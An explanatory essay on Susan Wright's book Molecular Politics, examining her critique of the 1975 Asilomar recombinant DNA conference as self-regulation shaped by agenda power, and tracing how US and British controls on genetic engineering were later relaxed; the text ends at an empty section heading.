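# Susan Wright's Molecular Politics and its critique of Asilomar as a model of self-regulation

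## What was the Asilomar conference, and what does Molecular Politics cover?

The Asilomar conference was a meeting about the safety of recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, usually so that a bacterium will copy it. It took place at a conference centre in Pacific Grove, California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. Most participants were molecular biologists, and their main task was to decide whether to resume experiments that the field had voluntarily put off the summer before. Their recommendations became the first working rules for this research in the United States. The conference has since become a standard example of self-regulation in science, in which the people who carry out a risky activity control it themselves, with little outside authority over them.

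Susan Wright's *Molecular Politics* (1994) is a history of how the United States and Britain introduced controls on genetic engineering and later dismantled them. Wright, a historian of science at the University of Michigan, treats Asilomar as an important part of that history but portrays it less favourably than its organisers do.

### The experiment behind the alarm

In the late 1960s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, became interested in SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Some viruses carry genes from one bacterium to another, and Berg wanted to know whether SV40 could likewise carry foreign genes into animal cells. His group planned to join SV40's DNA to bacterial genes, and his graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put the virus's DNA into the bacterium *Escherichia coli* to see whether the bacterium copied it.

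The choice of bacterium caused concern because *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and SV40 can make human cells in a laboratory dish behave like tumour cells. Peterson explains in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (2010) that laboratories used a strain called K12, which most researchers believed could no longer live outside the laboratory. Microbiologists still feared that K12 carrying viral genes might come into contact with the *E. coli* in people's intestines. They also had reason to doubt their colleagues' precautions, since many people entering the field had trained in biochemistry and had little practice handling infectious organisms.

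Mertz described the plan at a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York in June 1971. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) gives the fullest chronology of what followed. Fredrickson directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) during the later controversy. Berg consulted other scientists and in the autumn told his group that they would postpone the *E. coli* step but go ahead with the rest. In 1972 they spliced three *E. coli* genes and a piece of a bacterial virus into SV40 DNA. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) calls the result, which was never put into *E. coli*, the first man-made DNA hybrid.

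### From a telephone call to a moratorium

Berg's method was slow and needed several enzymes, but within a year there was a much easier one, which Berg said "made it possible for anybody to do anything." Herbert Boyer's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, had isolated an enzyme that leaves "sticky" ends when it cuts DNA, and these ends join to any other DNA cut by the same enzyme. Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford used it to combine two plasmids, small rings of bacterial DNA, each with a gene for resistance to a different antibiotic. *E. coli* took up the hybrid and copied it.

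Boyer described this work in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, one of a series of informal summer meetings for researchers. Two listeners asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of the NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to make time for a discussion of the hazards. On the last morning, within about half an hour, the participants who had not yet gone home voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee. They also voted to publish their letter, and the journal *Science* printed it that September. (An earlier meeting at Asilomar, in January 1973, had dealt with tumour viruses and hardly touched on recombinant DNA.)

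The Academy turned to Berg, who met six colleagues and an observer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 17 April 1974. Their report came out on 18 July, signed by eleven people, including Boyer and Cohen. In it they called for a moratorium, asking scientists throughout the world to voluntarily defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new plasmids that carried antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, where such strains did not already have that trait. The second would link DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

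The report also advised researchers to think carefully before joining animal DNA to plasmids, asked the NIH director to appoint an advisory committee, and proposed an international meeting for early 1975. The signatories had no power to enforce the deferral, but Berg and Singer (1995), who later helped organise Asilomar, recall in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that scientists observed it universally despite widespread dismay.

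### Who met at Asilomar

Berg chaired the organising committee. The other members who served to the end were David Baltimore of MIT, Sydney Brenner of Britain's Medical Research Council, Richard Roblin of Harvard, and Singer. The Academy sponsored the conference, and the National Cancer Institute (part of the NIH) and the National Science Foundation funded it.

*Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, counts 155 participants, of whom 83 came from American research, government and industrial institutions, 51 came from comparable institutions abroad, and 21 represented the press. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, and Fredrickson both put the number of journalists at 16. The scientists were people the session chairs had chosen, people doing or considering recombinant DNA work, and experts who could help assess its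 hazards. Berg settled the final list himself. The journalists had to agree to file nothing until the conference ended.

Three working groups brought draft proposals, one on plasmids and bacterial viruses, one on animal viruses, and one on DNA from higher organisms. The proposals differed in strictness, and the participants argued over them for three days. On the third evening a panel of lawyers spoke about regulation and the scientists' legal liability if someone was harmed. The organisers then stayed up to write a provisional statement, and the participants had until noon the next day to accept or reject it.

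### The recommendations and the votes

The conference's final text, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), centers on containment, meaning measures that keep engineered organisms from escaping. Physical containment uses laboratory equipment and practices. Biological containment uses weakened bacteria that cannot survive in natural environments, and plasmids or viruses that can grow only in those bacteria. The statement sets out four levels of containment, to be matched to the estimated risk of each experiment.

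| Level | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not ordinarily exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
| Moderate | Copying random pieces of mammalian DNA in bacteria | Gloves, negative air pressure, weakened hosts and carriers |
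| High | Some work that makes dangerous human pathogens resistant to useful drugs | Air locks, showers, treatment of exhaust air and waste, rigorously tested weakened hosts |

The organisers presented these assignments as judgements rather than measurements. Their statement says that estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first" and calls the classifications interim, to be raised or lowered with experience. It also notes how little anyone knew about whether laboratory bacteria could survive outside, and that molecular biologists did not usually do the research that would answer the question.

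Three kinds of experiment fell outside the scale, and the statement says that nobody should do them with the containment then available: copying DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of culture with recombinant DNA that could make harmful products.

On the final morning Brenner proposed a test vote on a single sentence stating that work should proceed with appropriate safeguards and that "the pause is over". Berg recorded an overwhelming consensus in favour. The participants then went through the provisional statement section by section, voting on disputed points by show of hands, before Berg called for a vote on the whole statement. Four or five people opposed it. Fredrickson names Cohen, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, and James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky have said they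 voted against it too.

At least three of these opponents were not asking for tighter rules. Watson had signed the call for a moratorium, but at Asilomar he wanted it lifted without the kind of restrictions the plasmid group proposed. Lederberg feared that the group's recommendations would harden into legislation. Cohen protested that he could not support a text whose wording he had not seen. His complaint had some basis, because the organisers redrafted the statement after everyone had left, using the votes and later written comments. The final version omitted one section, which the participants had never reached. Instead, the organisers sent the Academy an outline of how compliance might be monitored, attached to their report.

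### Did the conference end the moratorium?

Later accounts disagree about whether the conference ended the moratorium or called for it. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for a research institute concerned with risks from AI, writes that the meeting ended it. A recent history article, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025), describes the participants as calling for a voluntary pause. The moratorium dates from the July 1974 report, and the Summary Statement lists whether it "should end" among the questions before the meeting. The participants concluded in the statement that most of the work "should proceed" under safeguards, so the conference ended the moratorium.

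Asilomar did not free every experiment, however, which may explain some of the confusion. The new list kept toxin genes from the 1974 list and added highly pathogenic organisms and large-scale work. Experiments with animal viruses came off the list, but most now required weakened bacteria and carriers, which were expected, according to the statement, to become available only "in the near future". A researcher who wanted to put tumour-virus DNA into *E. coli*, as Berg's group had planned in 1971, was allowed to in principle but in most cases still had to wait.

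### From the statement to the 1976 guidelines

The NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) first met on 28 February 1975, the day after the conference closed, and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal support. The Academy approved the revised version on 20 May. The RAC spent much of the following year drafting more permanent guidelines, which the NIH issued on 23 June 1976. Compliance was a condition of NIH funding but voluntary for other laboratories, including those of companies that paid for their own research.

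In Britain, a government working party reported to Parliament in January 1975, a month before Asilomar, and the country later set up the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG). GMAG was the British counterpart of the RAC, but its members included trade union representatives.

### The celebrated version

Berg and Singer's article for the twentieth anniversary tells the story favourably. In their account, scientists noticed a possible danger early, stopped work voluntarily, agreed on strict rules and relaxed them as they learned more. No documented harm to public health followed, and the field avoided restrictive national legislation. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, calls the meeting "near-mythic" and observes that people now treat it as a model to copy.

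### Wright and her book

Wright trained as a natural scientist before she became a historian, according to Disarmament Insight's *How arms control's past shapes its future* (2008). She directed the Science and Society Program at the University of Michigan's Residential College. Much of her other work concerns biological weapons, including archival research on the origins of the 1972 treaty that bans them. In *Terrorists and biological weapons* (2006), she traces how officials in the Clinton administration came to see bioterrorism as a major threat despite informed dissent. In the essay, she treats terms that look fixed, such as "biological weapon", as products of particular political circumstances.

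*Molecular Politics* covers the years 1972 to 1982 and compares the United States and Britain throughout. Wright drew on archives, government records, and interviews with scientists, industry executives, politicians and trade unionists in both countries. The book is 616 pages long, including about a hundred pages of references.

Molecular Politics orders its chapters unusually for a history of a safety debate. Wright begins with government support for science since 1945 and the interests that grew up around it. The second chapter follows genetic engineering as a business, from the first gene-splicing experiments to what she calls the "cloning gold rush" of 1979 to 1982. The third chapter goes back to 1972 to cover the hazards, the moratorium and Asilomar, so readers already know who stood to gain from the technology when they reach the conference. The fourth chapter covers the first government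 controls in both countries, which Wright describes as variations on "the Asilomar legacy". The next four cover the dispute over the hazards, the defeat of legislation in Congress, the first revision of the NIH guidelines, and the early work of GMAG. The ninth and tenth cover the dismantling of the NIH controls from 1979 onwards.

Wright states her thesis most compactly in the abstract of a companion essay, *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (posted online in 2016, with references that stop at 1994). She argues that social interests, rather than the resolution of technical problems, settled the issues that genetic engineering raised. She means the interests of national governments, transnational corporations, genetic engineering firms, scientists, and sections of the public. To weigh them, she combines criticism of pluralism, the view that policy emerges from open competition among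 many groups, with the French philosopher Michel Foucault's work on power and discourse. A discourse is a shared way of framing an issue that affects which questions and speakers count. On this reading, Asilomar set the pattern for later policy by treating genetic engineering as a technical matter for biomedical researchers to manage.

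## Why does Wright treat Asilomar as a political event?

Wright called Asilomar "an inherently political event" in a 2025 email, which the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson quoted in *Spineless. Again*. She wrote that the conference was designed to support an earlier decision that the NIH would develop voluntary safety controls, and that Berg and the other organisers therefore had to exclude the most fundamental questions about future military, industrial and medical uses.

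Wright's claim that Asilomar was a political event depends on a broad idea of power, which she took partly from political science and partly from Foucault. Little about the meeting looks like politics in the ordinary sense. Nobody forced the participants to agree, and the few who opposed the final statement did so openly.

### Power over the agenda

Wright argues against pluralism, whose best-known example is Robert Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961). Dahl studied New Haven by choosing several contested decisions and recording whose proposals won. Different people won on different issues, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city. Asilomar would look open by the same test, since Watson, Lederberg and Cohen, who were among the most prominent scientists there, lost the final vote.

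Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in 1962 that this method misses a second "face" of power. People also exercise power when they confine debate to questions that cannot hurt them. Bachrach and Baratz called the result a nondecision, meaning a demand that is blocked before anyone votes on it. This is agenda power, the ability to decide which questions a group discusses, as distinct from winning the argument about them. Steven Lukes argued in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that power can also shape what people want, so that they never form the demand.

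Richard Merelman and other defenders of pluralism objected that nobody can observe a decision that did not happen, so researchers are free to find nondecisions wherever they like. Wright cites both sides of this debate in her companion essay. The objection is weaker for Asilomar than for many cases, because people proposed some of the missing topics and the organisers gave reasons for leaving them out.

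Foucault thought of power more as something that runs through everyday practices and ways of speaking than as a possession that one person uses against another. A discourse, in his sense, rules some things out, but it also creates categories and gives certain people the authority to apply them, without anyone having to plan it. Psychiatry, for example, created new diagnoses along with the experts entitled to make them.

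These ideas suggest two ways to study a meeting at which nearly everyone agreed. A historian interested in agenda power looks for topics that some people wanted to raise and others kept out, while one interested in discourse asks why people who disagreed about the rules still accepted the same description of the problem.

### How the organisers chose the participants

According to a 1996 review of *Molecular Politics*, Wright examines how the organisers chose participants, where the committee and panel members worked, and how the organisers framed the discussion and spread its results. The conference's own papers contain much of the relevant evidence.

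All five active organisers were biomedical researchers, and some had close ties to the bodies that funded biomedical research. Baltimore held an American Cancer Society professorship, and Brenner worked for the Medical Research Council, a public body that funded British medical research. Singer headed a laboratory section at the National Cancer Institute, which was part of the agency that would soon write the American rules. None of them represented laboratory technicians, a trade union or an environmental group.

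Asilomar's organizing committee gave each subject to a working group of four to six people, who picked the speakers and drafted proposals. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues explained in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that they wanted the experts in each area to decide what was relevant. They limited attendance to allow a frank discussion and did not seek official representatives from scientific or government agencies. They also chose not to publish proceedings, and proposed that the Academy keep the tapes for its archive and forbid anyone to copy them.

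This procedure favoured people who already saw the issue as one of laboratory hazards. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* gives the example of Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist whom the organisers briefly considered inviting. Donald Brown, who led the working group on DNA from higher organisms, asked Signer about the risks of combining such DNA with bacteria. Signer proposed to discuss eugenics and control over the direction of research instead, and the organisers did not invite him. He belonged to the Genetics and Society Group, which had formed two months earlier as a branch of the activist organisation Science for the People. The group held that scientists alone should not decide who would benefit from genetic engineering and who would bear its risks.

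Mertz, whose planned experiment had started the controversy, had taken Signer's course as a student and came to a similar view. In a 1977 interview she said that it was "for society to decide" whether a discovery was to its benefit. So people close to the research, and not only later historians, were asking the missing questions.

### What the organisers left out

Baltimore opened the conference by ruling out discussion of human genetic engineering and military use. He thought the ethical and political questions raised by human genetic engineering could obscure the technical discussion. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), a summary of Cobb's article, adds that the organisers knew many participants were worried about biological warfare. The organisers justified leaving it out by pointing to the 1972 treaty that banned biological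 weapons.

The treaty turned out to be a poor reason for not discussing biological weapons at Asilomar, because it had not stopped the Soviet weapons effort. Three respected Soviet scientists at the conference hid their links to that effort, which was planning secret work with recombinant DNA. Discussing weapons there might not have exposed them.

The timetable left little room for anything except science. The National Academy of Sciences' *Program, International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) lists 31 speakers and panel chairs, four of them lawyers and the rest scientists. One lawyer spoke on public policy on the first afternoon, and the other three shared the third evening. The first of their talks was to "touch on ethical issues insofar as responsibility is concerned".

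Baltimore's two exclusions did not cover industrial use, and Berg and colleagues warned in the Summary Statement that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture might cause serious problems "in the longer term". Their ban on growing more than ten litres of potentially harmful cultures mattered more to a future manufacturer than to a typical laboratory. But they offered no plan for overseeing factories. Wright's statement that the organisers excluded industrial questions is therefore a little strong, since they mostly postponed them.

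Military use was not entirely absent from the conference either. In its report to the conference, the plasmid working group (Cohen, Novick and colleagues, *Proposed Guidelines on Potential Biohazards Associated with Experiments Involving Genetically Altered Microorganisms*) urged an international treaty against making genetically altered microbes for military purposes. The group also wanted an international body to approve any deliberate release of such microbes into the environment.

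The organisers had the working groups' papers distributed at the meeting, so they were not hiding the subject from participants. Yet neither proposal appears in the Summary Statement, which gave the conference's published conclusions. The absence of a demand that a group of insiders had made in writing comes close to what Bachrach and Baratz meant by a nondecision.

### How the issue became laboratory safety

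With those topics set aside, the main question was how to do the experiments without letting anything dangerous escape. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign group GMWatch, called this a focus "on the means, not the ends". The molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer similarly complained, in the year of the conference, that Asilomar gave "no explicit consideration" to the broader social or ethical implications. Inf'OGM, a French site critical of genetically modified crops, reprints the passage.

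Foucault's idea of discourse is useful here because describing the problem as one of escape gave biologists something to do. They could design weakened bacteria, and participants held unscheduled workshops in their free time to plan this. Part of a dispute about public policy became a research project that molecular biologists were best placed to carry out.

Most of the known opponents accepted this description too. None of the objections from Watson, Lederberg and Cohen required the meeting to widen its subject. Kourilsky had a more fundamental complaint, and Fredrickson quotes him as recalling that some of the basic questions were "not confronted at all".

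The biologists' authority was less secure than it looked, even on the technical question, because whether engineered bacteria survive in the gut or in sewage is a matter for specialists in infection and microbial ecology. The organisers knew this and gave most of the first morning to such specialists, who spoke about salmonella in people and farm animals and about how plasmids spread. Treating the issue as technical could bring in new kinds of scientist, but it gave technicians and the public no obvious reason to attend. Hurlbut also sees the conference's legacy more in its approach to self-regulation than in its specific rules.

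### Did the meeting serve an earlier decision?

In her 2025 statement, Wright says that the agenda was narrow and also that the meeting was designed to support a decision already made. The chronology fits this second claim, since the call for a moratorium had already included a request for an NIH committee to devise guidelines. By February 1975 the committee existed, and the conference programme included a talk on its role. The participants therefore had no real opportunity to choose between NIH guidelines and, for example, an independent regulator, and were mostly deciding what the guidelines would contain.

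It is harder to show that the organisers designed the meeting for this purpose. They may only have wanted expert advice before the committee began its work, which would also fit the sequence of events. The content of the rules was still undecided, since the working groups disagreed about how strict to be. "Voluntary" needs some qualification, because the NIH later made compliance a condition of its funding. The email is a short statement to a sympathetic reader. Wain-Hobson writes for Biosafety Now, a group concerned with risky virology research, and Wright is a member.

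### Researchers' autonomy and the interests of industry

Critics of Asilomar often claim both that its narrow agenda protected researchers' freedom to run their own affairs and that it served industry. The 1996 review of Wright's book attributes the framing to both interests, but the evidence for the two claims is very different.

Strong evidence suggests that the scientists wanted to protect their autonomy. Watson and John Tooze later wrote in *The DNA Story* (1981) that scientists had not wanted overconfident lawyers or self-appointed bioethicists to block their experiments. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers at the conference, recalls in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that he and his colleagues warned the scientists that others would step in if they did not act.

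For enforcement, Cohen and colleagues in the plasmid group wanted each institution to have a biohazards committee whose reviews would be public. But the committee could only advise, and the scientist in charge of an experiment would have the final say. The group reasoned in part that a poorly informed local committee might otherwise veto worthwhile research.

There is much less evidence that industry played a role by February 1975. In her book's table of contents, Wright dates "visions of a commercial future" to 1974–1976 and has genetic engineering entering "the business arena" only from 1976. The earliest company-related documents cited in her companion essay also come from 1976, including a memorandum from the British firm Imperial Chemical Industries and a record of a June meeting between the NIH director and private companies. Cobb notes that company representatives attended Asilomar,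 but their presence does not establish that they influenced the agenda.

Commercial plans were further along at Stanford. In May 1974 the *New York Times* reported that bacteria carrying animal genes might one day produce insulin. Niels Reimers of the university's licensing office read the article and persuaded a hesitant Cohen to seek a patent, and Stanford applied for one that November.

Berg knew about the patent application before the conference. John Morrow, his graduate student, had worked with Cohen and Boyer on copying frog DNA in bacteria, and wrote to Berg in January 1975 after learning that the application did not name him as an inventor. Two weeks before Asilomar, Reimers reported a discussion with Stanford biochemists about how it would look to file a patent while telling other scientists to "go slow". Berg feared that news of the patent would derail the safety discussions, so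 he kept quiet. At the conference, Robert Helling, another of Cohen's collaborators, asked Cohen about the application, but Cohen refused to discuss it.

Berg's silence is a good example of agenda power, since most participants could not debate a financial interest they did not know about. But the interest belonged to universities and inventors, so it is weak evidence of industry pressure. Berg himself had reservations about patenting academic work, and Cohen told Stanford's attorney that he would not gain personally. Boyer had commercial ambitions, but he did not co-found the biotechnology company Genentech until April 1976. The claim that Asilomar served industry therefore depends mainly on how companies later used its framing.

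### Was a narrow agenda necessary?

Berg defends Asilomar's narrow agenda by arguing that it made agreement possible. InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering* quotes his view that a conference seeking consensus among contentious views would be "doomed to acrimony". He was thinking of later controversies, but the same reasoning applies to 1975, since people who disagree completely about eugenics can still agree on air locks and weakened bacteria.

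A meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary gives him some support. About 300 people attended, including conservationists, bioethicists, lawyers and security experts. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Los Angeles Review of Books, 2025) says their interests were too varied for a single focused discussion like the one in 1975. Wain-Hobson quotes a report in *Science* that participants reached no consensus on many subjects, including dangerous pathogens and synthetic cells. Richard Roberts, a molecular biologist who attended both conferences, was disappointed that the second had no clear agenda.

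However, the 2025 participants agreed to oppose research on biological weapons, one of the two subjects that Baltimore had ruled out. Wain-Hobson considers this an easy position to take, because hardly anyone defends such weapons. If he is right, the 1975 organisers could probably have included a statement on weapons without losing the agreement they wanted, especially since one of their working groups had already drafted one. Berg's argument works better for human genetic engineering, which would have given the participants much more to disagree about.

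Wright could accept much of this defence without giving up her main point. A chair who drops a divisive subject for sensible reasons is still using power over the agenda. It then matters whether someone else takes up the subject, and the organisers did not propose a body to consider either weapons or human genetic engineering.

### Krimsky's criticism and doubts about the theory

Some of the evidence for these exclusions was in print before Wright's book. In *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky described Baltimore's opening remarks and criticised the conference for treating risk too technically and leaving out broader ethical and social considerations. He and Wright largely agree about what was missing.

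Krimsky criticises the narrow scope of the discussion, which organisers could in principle fix by inviting more people and adding more topics. Wright also asks who gained authority from that narrow scope, and she traces its effects on later policy. If she is right, an extra session on ethics would have changed little as long as the same researchers decided what it covered.

The 1996 reviewer admired Wright's research but expected her combination of interest analysis and Foucault to produce some theoretical incompatibilities. One is that a historian who argues that an agenda served researchers' interests normally treats those interests as existing before the debate began. Foucault thought that discourse helps to form people's identities and aims, so their interests cannot simply be a starting point. Wright cites an essay on Foucault by Nancy Hartsock, who raised the related problem that if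 power is everywhere, it becomes difficult to say who dominates whom. Wright also cites Steve Woolgar, who questioned explanations based on interests because the analyst has to decide which interests to attribute to people.

These problems affect some of Wright's claims more than others. Baltimore's exclusion of weapons and Berg's silence about the patent are examples of agenda power whether or not Foucault was right. But Wright needs the idea of discourse for her larger claim that Asilomar set the pattern for later policy, because the organisers could control discussion only during the three and a half days of the meeting. They had no authority over what Congress, the NIH or the British government would discuss afterwards.

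## What weakened the controls on genetic engineering after 1975?

The NIH rules of June 1976 were the strictest that most American researchers would face. By 1982 most recombinant DNA experiments needed only basic laboratory precautions, and Congress had passed no law on the subject. Many participants say this happened because the research proved safer than they had feared. Wright argues that people with a stake in the research decided which hazards mattered, and that policy followed from their choice.

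### The meetings at Bethesda, Falmouth and Ascot

Wright's argument begins with three scientific meetings, which she first analysed in a 1986 article. All three dealt largely with the laboratory strain *E. coli* K12.

The first meeting took place in Bethesda, Maryland, on 31 August 1976, ten weeks after the NIH issued its guidelines. A small group of molecular biologists and specialists in gut bacteria considered whether foreign genes could make K12 dangerous. They thought an epidemic very unlikely, because K12 survives poorly in the gut and a bacterium needs several traits at once to cause disease and spread. They were less sure about smaller dangers, such as illness in a laboratory worker. According to Wright, who used the unpublished transcript, some participants wanted to concentrate on epidemics because that was what the public feared. One called this "molecular politics, not molecular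 biology", and Wright drew on the phrase for the titles of her article and book.

About fifty scientists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 to review the evidence in more detail. Some reported that K12 disappeared within days from volunteers who swallowed it, and others that adding genes from disease-causing bacteria had failed to make it virulent. On 14 July the chair, Sherwood Gorbach, an infectious disease specialist at Tufts University, wrote to Fredrickson that the participants unanimously agreed that inserting DNA in the laboratory could not turn K12 into an epidemic pathogen. Ten days later the *New York Times* published a piece headed "No Sci-Fi Nightmare after All", which Wright lists among her sources. The Falmouth papers did not appear in a journal until 1978, so for months journalists and congressional staff relied mainly on Gorbach's summary.

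Two participants, Jonathan King of MIT and Richard Goldstein of Harvard Medical School, objected to that summary. They agreed that K12 itself was unlikely to cause an epidemic, but they told the NIH that the meeting had reached no agreement on whether K12 could pass its new DNA to hardier bacteria that live in people.

The third meeting, at Ascot in England from 27 to 29 January 1978, brought American and European virologists together to discuss copying viral DNA in bacteria, which was close to the experiment Berg had postponed in 1971. The virologists concluded that viral DNA inside K12 was no more dangerous than the virus itself, and usually less so. The NIH published their report that March and used it to justify lower containment for such work.

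Wright's main objection is that scientists and officials presented a narrow agreement as a broad one. The Falmouth finding concerned only the risk of an epidemic from one strain of bacteria. It did not cover illness confined to the infected person, transfer of DNA to other bacteria, research with other host organisms, or industrial-scale production. Someone who heard only that scientists had ruled out an epidemic could easily assume that they had settled these questions too.

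Starting with epidemics made scientific sense, because they were the worst outcome anyone had proposed and most laboratories used the K12 strain. The objection therefore applies more to how the findings reached the public than to the meetings themselves.

### The defeat of federal legislation

Several members of Congress wanted a law that would extend the 1976 guidelines to private companies. Fredrickson recounts this effort in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, written soon after the events. Senator Dale Bumpers introduced the first of twelve bills in February 1977. Later that month the NIH invited leading scientists to read passages from the proposed legislation, including those setting heavy penalties. Fredrickson writes that this reading and a bitter public forum two weeks later ended the scientists' indifference.

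Senator Edward Kennedy introduced the Carter administration's bill on 1 April and then rewrote it. His version would have set up a national commission, which Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) compares to the bodies that regulated atomic energy.

Scientists organised against the bills. Harlyn Halvorson, president of the American Society for Microbiology, coordinated much of the lobbying, and Wright used his telephone log as a source. More than a hundred participants at the 1977 Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, the meeting where scientists had raised the alarm four years earlier, signed a letter warning Congress against unnecessary restrictions. Distillations reports that Berg told a senator the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous".

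The lobbyists used the Falmouth summary and a new experiment by Cohen and his colleague Annie Chang, which showed that *E. coli* could cut and join pieces of foreign DNA inside its own cells. Chang and Cohen argued that recombinant DNA might therefore already occur in nature. Critics replied that the two had treated the bacteria to take up DNA and selected for the result they wanted. Kennedy postponed action on his bill in September 1977, citing new evidence of this kind.

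Wright calls her chapter on these events "Derailing Legislation" and treats biomedical research as an "affected industry", meaning that scientists lobbied much as a business facing regulation does. Fredrickson's account supports her on this point, since he also says that scientists' appeals came before Congress lost its enthusiasm for legislation. Conflict within Congress also contributed. Xconomy partly blames hostility between two House committee chairs. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* emphasises divisions among members, some of whom wanted strong penalties while others trusted scientists or preferred local rules. Most bills fail in any Congress, and these divisions made the recombinant DNA bills easier to stop.

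### How the NIH relaxed its rules

The RAC began to revise the guidelines in January 1977, six months after they came out. It published a proposal that September, and the NIH held a two-day hearing in December. Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible for the NIH, then ordered another round of comment and a second hearing, held in September 1978. The new guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979. They exempted many experiments, reduced containment for others, gave research institutions more responsibility, and included a procedure for further changes.

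The 1978 revision weakened the rules but also made the committee that oversaw them, the RAC, more representative, as critics had asked. Califano took over the appointment of its members from the NIH director and added more people who were not scientists.

Wright sees the next step as the start of the controls' dismantling. In 1979 Wallace Rowe, an NIH virologist, and Allan Campbell, a Stanford biologist who had been at Asilomar, proposed to exempt most work with K12 from the guidelines. K12 was so widely used that the exemption would have covered most recombinant DNA experiments in the country. The RAC backed a version of the plan, but Fredrickson adopted a more limited one in January 1980. Most K12 experiments stayed under the guidelines but needed only registration with a committee at the researcher's institution and the lowest level of containment.

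For companies, the alternative to a law was voluntary compliance. Wright cites a Commerce Department memorandum from about December 1977 on how to arrange it, and minutes of two meetings, in October 1978 and May 1979, between health officials and the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association. Companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly later submitted plans for large-scale production to the RAC, which sometimes had to decide whether to meet in private to protect trade secrets. The National Library of Medicine says that federal agencies "compelled" private laboratories to follow the guidelines. This seems too strong, because Fredrickson described the use of existing agency powers in early 1979 only as a way to explore an alternative to a new law.

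The business of genetic engineering grew quickly over the same years.

| Year | Controls | Business |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | NIH issues guidelines; Bethesda meeting | Genentech starts with about $100,000 in venture capital |
| 1977 | Falmouth meeting; Kennedy puts off his bill | Genentech's collaborators make a human hormone in *E. coli* |
| 1978 | Ascot meeting; NIH completes its first revision | Scientists and investors form Biogen; Eli Lilly backs Genentech's insulin |
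| 1980 | Most K12 work moves to the lowest containment | Genentech raises about $35 million from its first public share sale |
| 1981 | RAC considers making the guidelines voluntary | Cetus, a California firm, raises more than $100 million |

Commercial investment can explain only part of the weakening of the controls, because most of the money arrived after the threat of legislation had passed. Drug companies had already asked for changes to the guidelines in 1976, but when Kennedy put off his bill, Genentech was less than two years old and had nothing to sell. Scientists' wish to get on with their work better explains the events of 1977. Commercial pressure is a more plausible explanation from 1978 onwards, especially for the rules on large-scale production.

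Poor enforcement also weakened the controls. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* points out that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules during the race to clone the insulin gene, even though the guidelines were binding at their university.

### What happened in Britain

Wright uses Britain to test whether different politics produced different rules for the same science. GMAG began work around the end of 1976 with scientists, employers, representatives of the public interest, and four members nominated by trade unions. The unions were mainly concerned with the safety of laboratory workers.

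Fredrickson says that the Americans wrote a detailed code, while the British started with minimum rules and developed them case by case. From August 1978, British regulations required anyone planning genetic engineering, including companies, to notify the authorities. The United States never passed a general requirement of that kind.

According to the 1996 review of Wright's book, the unions' influence made British policy differ from American policy between 1976 and 1978. After that, pressure for deregulation and worry about foreign competition overcame the union members' reservations, and the two countries' policies became similar again. In 1980 the British government helped launch a biotechnology company, Celltech, with about £12 million in public and private money.

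GMAG relaxed its rules partly by adopting a new way of estimating risk, which Brenner, one of the organisers of Asilomar, had proposed. It broke the danger of an experiment into three factors:

risk = access × expression × damage

Access is the chance that an escaped organism, or its DNA, reaches vulnerable cells in a person. Expression is the chance that the inserted gene makes its product there, and damage is the chance that the product does harm. Because the scheme multiplies the three, a very low value for one can outweigh high values for the others. K12's low access score allowed many experiments to move to lower containment. The scheme made the reasoning easier to check, but people still had to guess the values for many experiments.

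Wright's comparison of the United States and Britain is good evidence that institutions affected the rules between 1976 and 1978. Scientists in both countries read the same papers and attended many of the same meetings, so the scientific evidence alone cannot explain why the rules differed.

Wright's comparison of the United States and Britain is much weaker evidence about why their rules later converged. New evidence and commercial competition reached both countries at about the same time, and either could have produced the same result. The two cases were also not independent, since each government worried about losing research to the other country. A better test would be what changed the minds of the union members on GMAG, Britain's Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group. If they accepted the new evidence about E. coli K12, that would support the scientists' explanation, but if they still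 had doubts and gave way over jobs or investment, that would support Wright's.

### Did the evidence justify weaker rules?

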